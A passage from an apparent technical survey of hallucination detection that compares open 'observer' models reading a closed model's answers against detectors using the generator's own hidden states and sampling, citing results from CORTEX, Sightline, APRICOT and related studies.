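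The best analyzer's lead also depends on which ReDeEP score is used. Singh and colleagues compare their results with ReDeEP scores of 0.733 and 0.746, but Rathmayr and colleagues cite 0.824 for ReDeEP on answers by Llama 2 13B, which would reduce the lead to 0.013. The comparison therefore shows that an observer with labels can do well, but not that it does better than a detector with access to the generator.

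The analyzers' results for individual generators do not help either, because the data had no record of which model wrote each answer. Singh and colleagues instead assigned the six models' names to artificial groups of 377 answers.

### Reading the answer with and without the source

An observer may recognise a claim from its own training, whatever the document says. Furumai, Haruta and colleagues (2026), in *CORTEX*, try to isolate the source's influence by running each answer through the observer twice, once with the source and once without it. For answer token *i*, they subtract one final-layer hidden state from the other:

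Δᵢ = hᵢ(with source) − hᵢ(without source)

Both runs use the same answer, so much of what the observer gets from the answer alone should cancel out. The method assumes that a supported token changes more, or more consistently, than an invented one.

A token can also depend on the source indirectly. Suppose a document says that a shop had 36 pens and sold 10, and the answer repeats these numbers before concluding that 26 are left. The number 26 appears nowhere in the document, but it follows from tokens that do depend on it. The method therefore also computes how much of a token's change the earlier answer tokens do not explain, using the observer's attention weights:

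cᵢ = Δᵢ − Σⱼ aᵢⱼ Δⱼ

The sum runs over the earlier tokens of the answer. A small neural network trained on marked tokens uses both Δ and c. A final step smooths the scores, because people usually mark errors as continuous passages.

With each of three observers, CORTEX located unsupported tokens better than five other detectors, including versions of SAPLMA and the ICR probe that read the text only with the source. The tests used the question-answering part of RAGTruth and a second set of questions, for which GPT-4o had labelled whole sentences.

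### Observers compared with the generator's own signals

To measure what a customer loses by not seeing the generator's internal signals, researchers have to run the same detector on both the generator and the model that reads its answers. Rathmayr and colleagues did not do this, but two other tests did, with open models as the generators.

Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, trained classifiers to find the first token of each unsupported passage in answers by Mistral 7B. They used Mistral's own hidden states in one version and those of SmolLM2, an observer with 1.7 billion parameters, in the other. These are the PR-AUCs, where guessing would score 0.005:

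| Classifier | Mistral's own states | SmolLM2's states |
|---|---|---|
| Network scoring each token separately | 0.172 | 0.130 |
| Recurrent network | 0.205 | 0.193 |
| Recurrent network with sequence rules | 0.172 | 0.227 |
| The same with attention | 0.221 | 0.242 |
| BERT with sequence rules | 0.043 | 0.079 |

The sequence rules prevent impossible predictions, such as an error that continues without having started. The smaller observer gave the best result overall, but the two simplest classifiers did better with Mistral's own states. The test contained only 57 error starts, and each result comes from a single training run.

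The choice of layers adds more uncertainty. In a separate test on SmolLM2's own answers, replacing the chosen layers with random ones raised the simplest classifier's PR-AUC from 0.330 to 0.380. That change is more than twice SmolLM2's 0.021 lead over Mistral, so the results suggest that the two perform about equally more strongly than they suggest that SmolLM2 does better.

In a second comparison, Xu and colleagues tested Sightline, which identifies the parts of a prompt that an output used. They treated each of four open models as closed in turn and had the other three read its outputs as observers, making 12 pairs. On the accuracy measure, observers scored between 4.2 points lower and 3.2 points higher than the generator reading its own outputs, and 0.4 points lower on average. As an observer, Qwen3 8B scored 14 to 16 points higher than a search for text shared by the prompt and the output.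 Training its classifier on labels for the other models' outputs did not improve its score.

This test did not involve hallucinations. The correct labels came from three language models that read only the prompt and the output, so the text alone was enough to determine them. An observer could therefore match the generator without recovering anything about the generator's uncertainty.

### Checking the text or measuring the generator's uncertainty

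Pesaranghader and Li (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, warn that when an open model computes the entropy of a closed model's answer, the result measures the open model's uncertainty. The score can be biased if the two models differ in knowledge or style. The two kinds of detector estimate different quantities:

- Sampling the closed model estimates P(answer | question) for the generator.
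- Reading its answer with an open model estimates how well the text fits the source, or the observer's own knowledge if there is no source.

In the Australia example, the two approaches would ideally give these results. The last column assumes an observer that has no source and would itself answer "Sydney":

| Generator's answer | Sampling the generator | Observer with a source naming Canberra | Observer without a source |
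|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra", by a lucky guess | False alarm | Accepted | False alarm |
| "Canberra", in every sample | Accepted | Accepted | False alarm |
| "Sydney", in every sample | Missed | Caught | Missed |

An open model with a good source can catch errors that the closed model repeats every time, which even a perfect measurement of the closed model's uncertainty would miss. Without a source, the open model can add mistakes of its own.

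One result for the Grounding Probe supports this distinction. When Rathmayr and colleagues trained the probe on the last token before the answer, its AUROC was only 0.52. The observer has not yet read the answer at that point, so it cannot check it. Semantic entropy probes work there because a generator's uncertainty can show before it answers.

APRICOT, a method from *Calibrating Large Language Models Using Their Generations Only* (2024), trains a second model to predict a particular language model's confidence from its input and output text. Its calibration was competitive with other methods on question answering without documents. Because the second model is trained for one generator, a customer would probably have to retrain it whenever the provider released a new version.

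### Answers from documents and answers from memory

An open observer is best suited to answers that should come from a supplied document, such as summaries or replies based on a company's manuals. The document contains the evidence, so the observer can compare the answer with it without already knowing the facts. The observer also does not need access to the generator's hidden reasoning. The Grounding Probe's observers took 0.06 to 0.20 seconds per answer on an A100 GPU.

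The check cannot catch mistakes in the document itself. It may also flag a true statement that the generator adds from memory, because the document doesn't mention it. How well the check works on long documents is uncertain, since Rathmayr and colleagues limited the text to 4,096 tokens and had no test examples near that limit.

When the generator answers from memory, the observer can compare the answer only with its own knowledge. The entity probes that Obeso and colleagues trained usually lost only 0.02 to 0.04 AUROC on another model's answers. But all of them did worse on text from larger models, possibly because the smaller observers lacked the knowledge to verify it. Their largest generator had 70 billion parameters, and the knowledge gap between a small observer and a frontier model may be much larger. If a closed model correctly cites an obscure court ruling, a small observer may be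 unable to tell the citation from an invented one.

Calculations are similarly hard to check. If a closed model hides its reasoning and returns only "26", the open model has no steps to check and would have to solve the problem itself.

For factual questions, the customer can search for relevant documents and give them to the open model along with the answer, as UniFact did with its text classifier. If the search finds nothing useful, the open model again has only its own knowledge to rely on, and repeated samples from the closed model are more direct evidence of whether the closed model was guessing.
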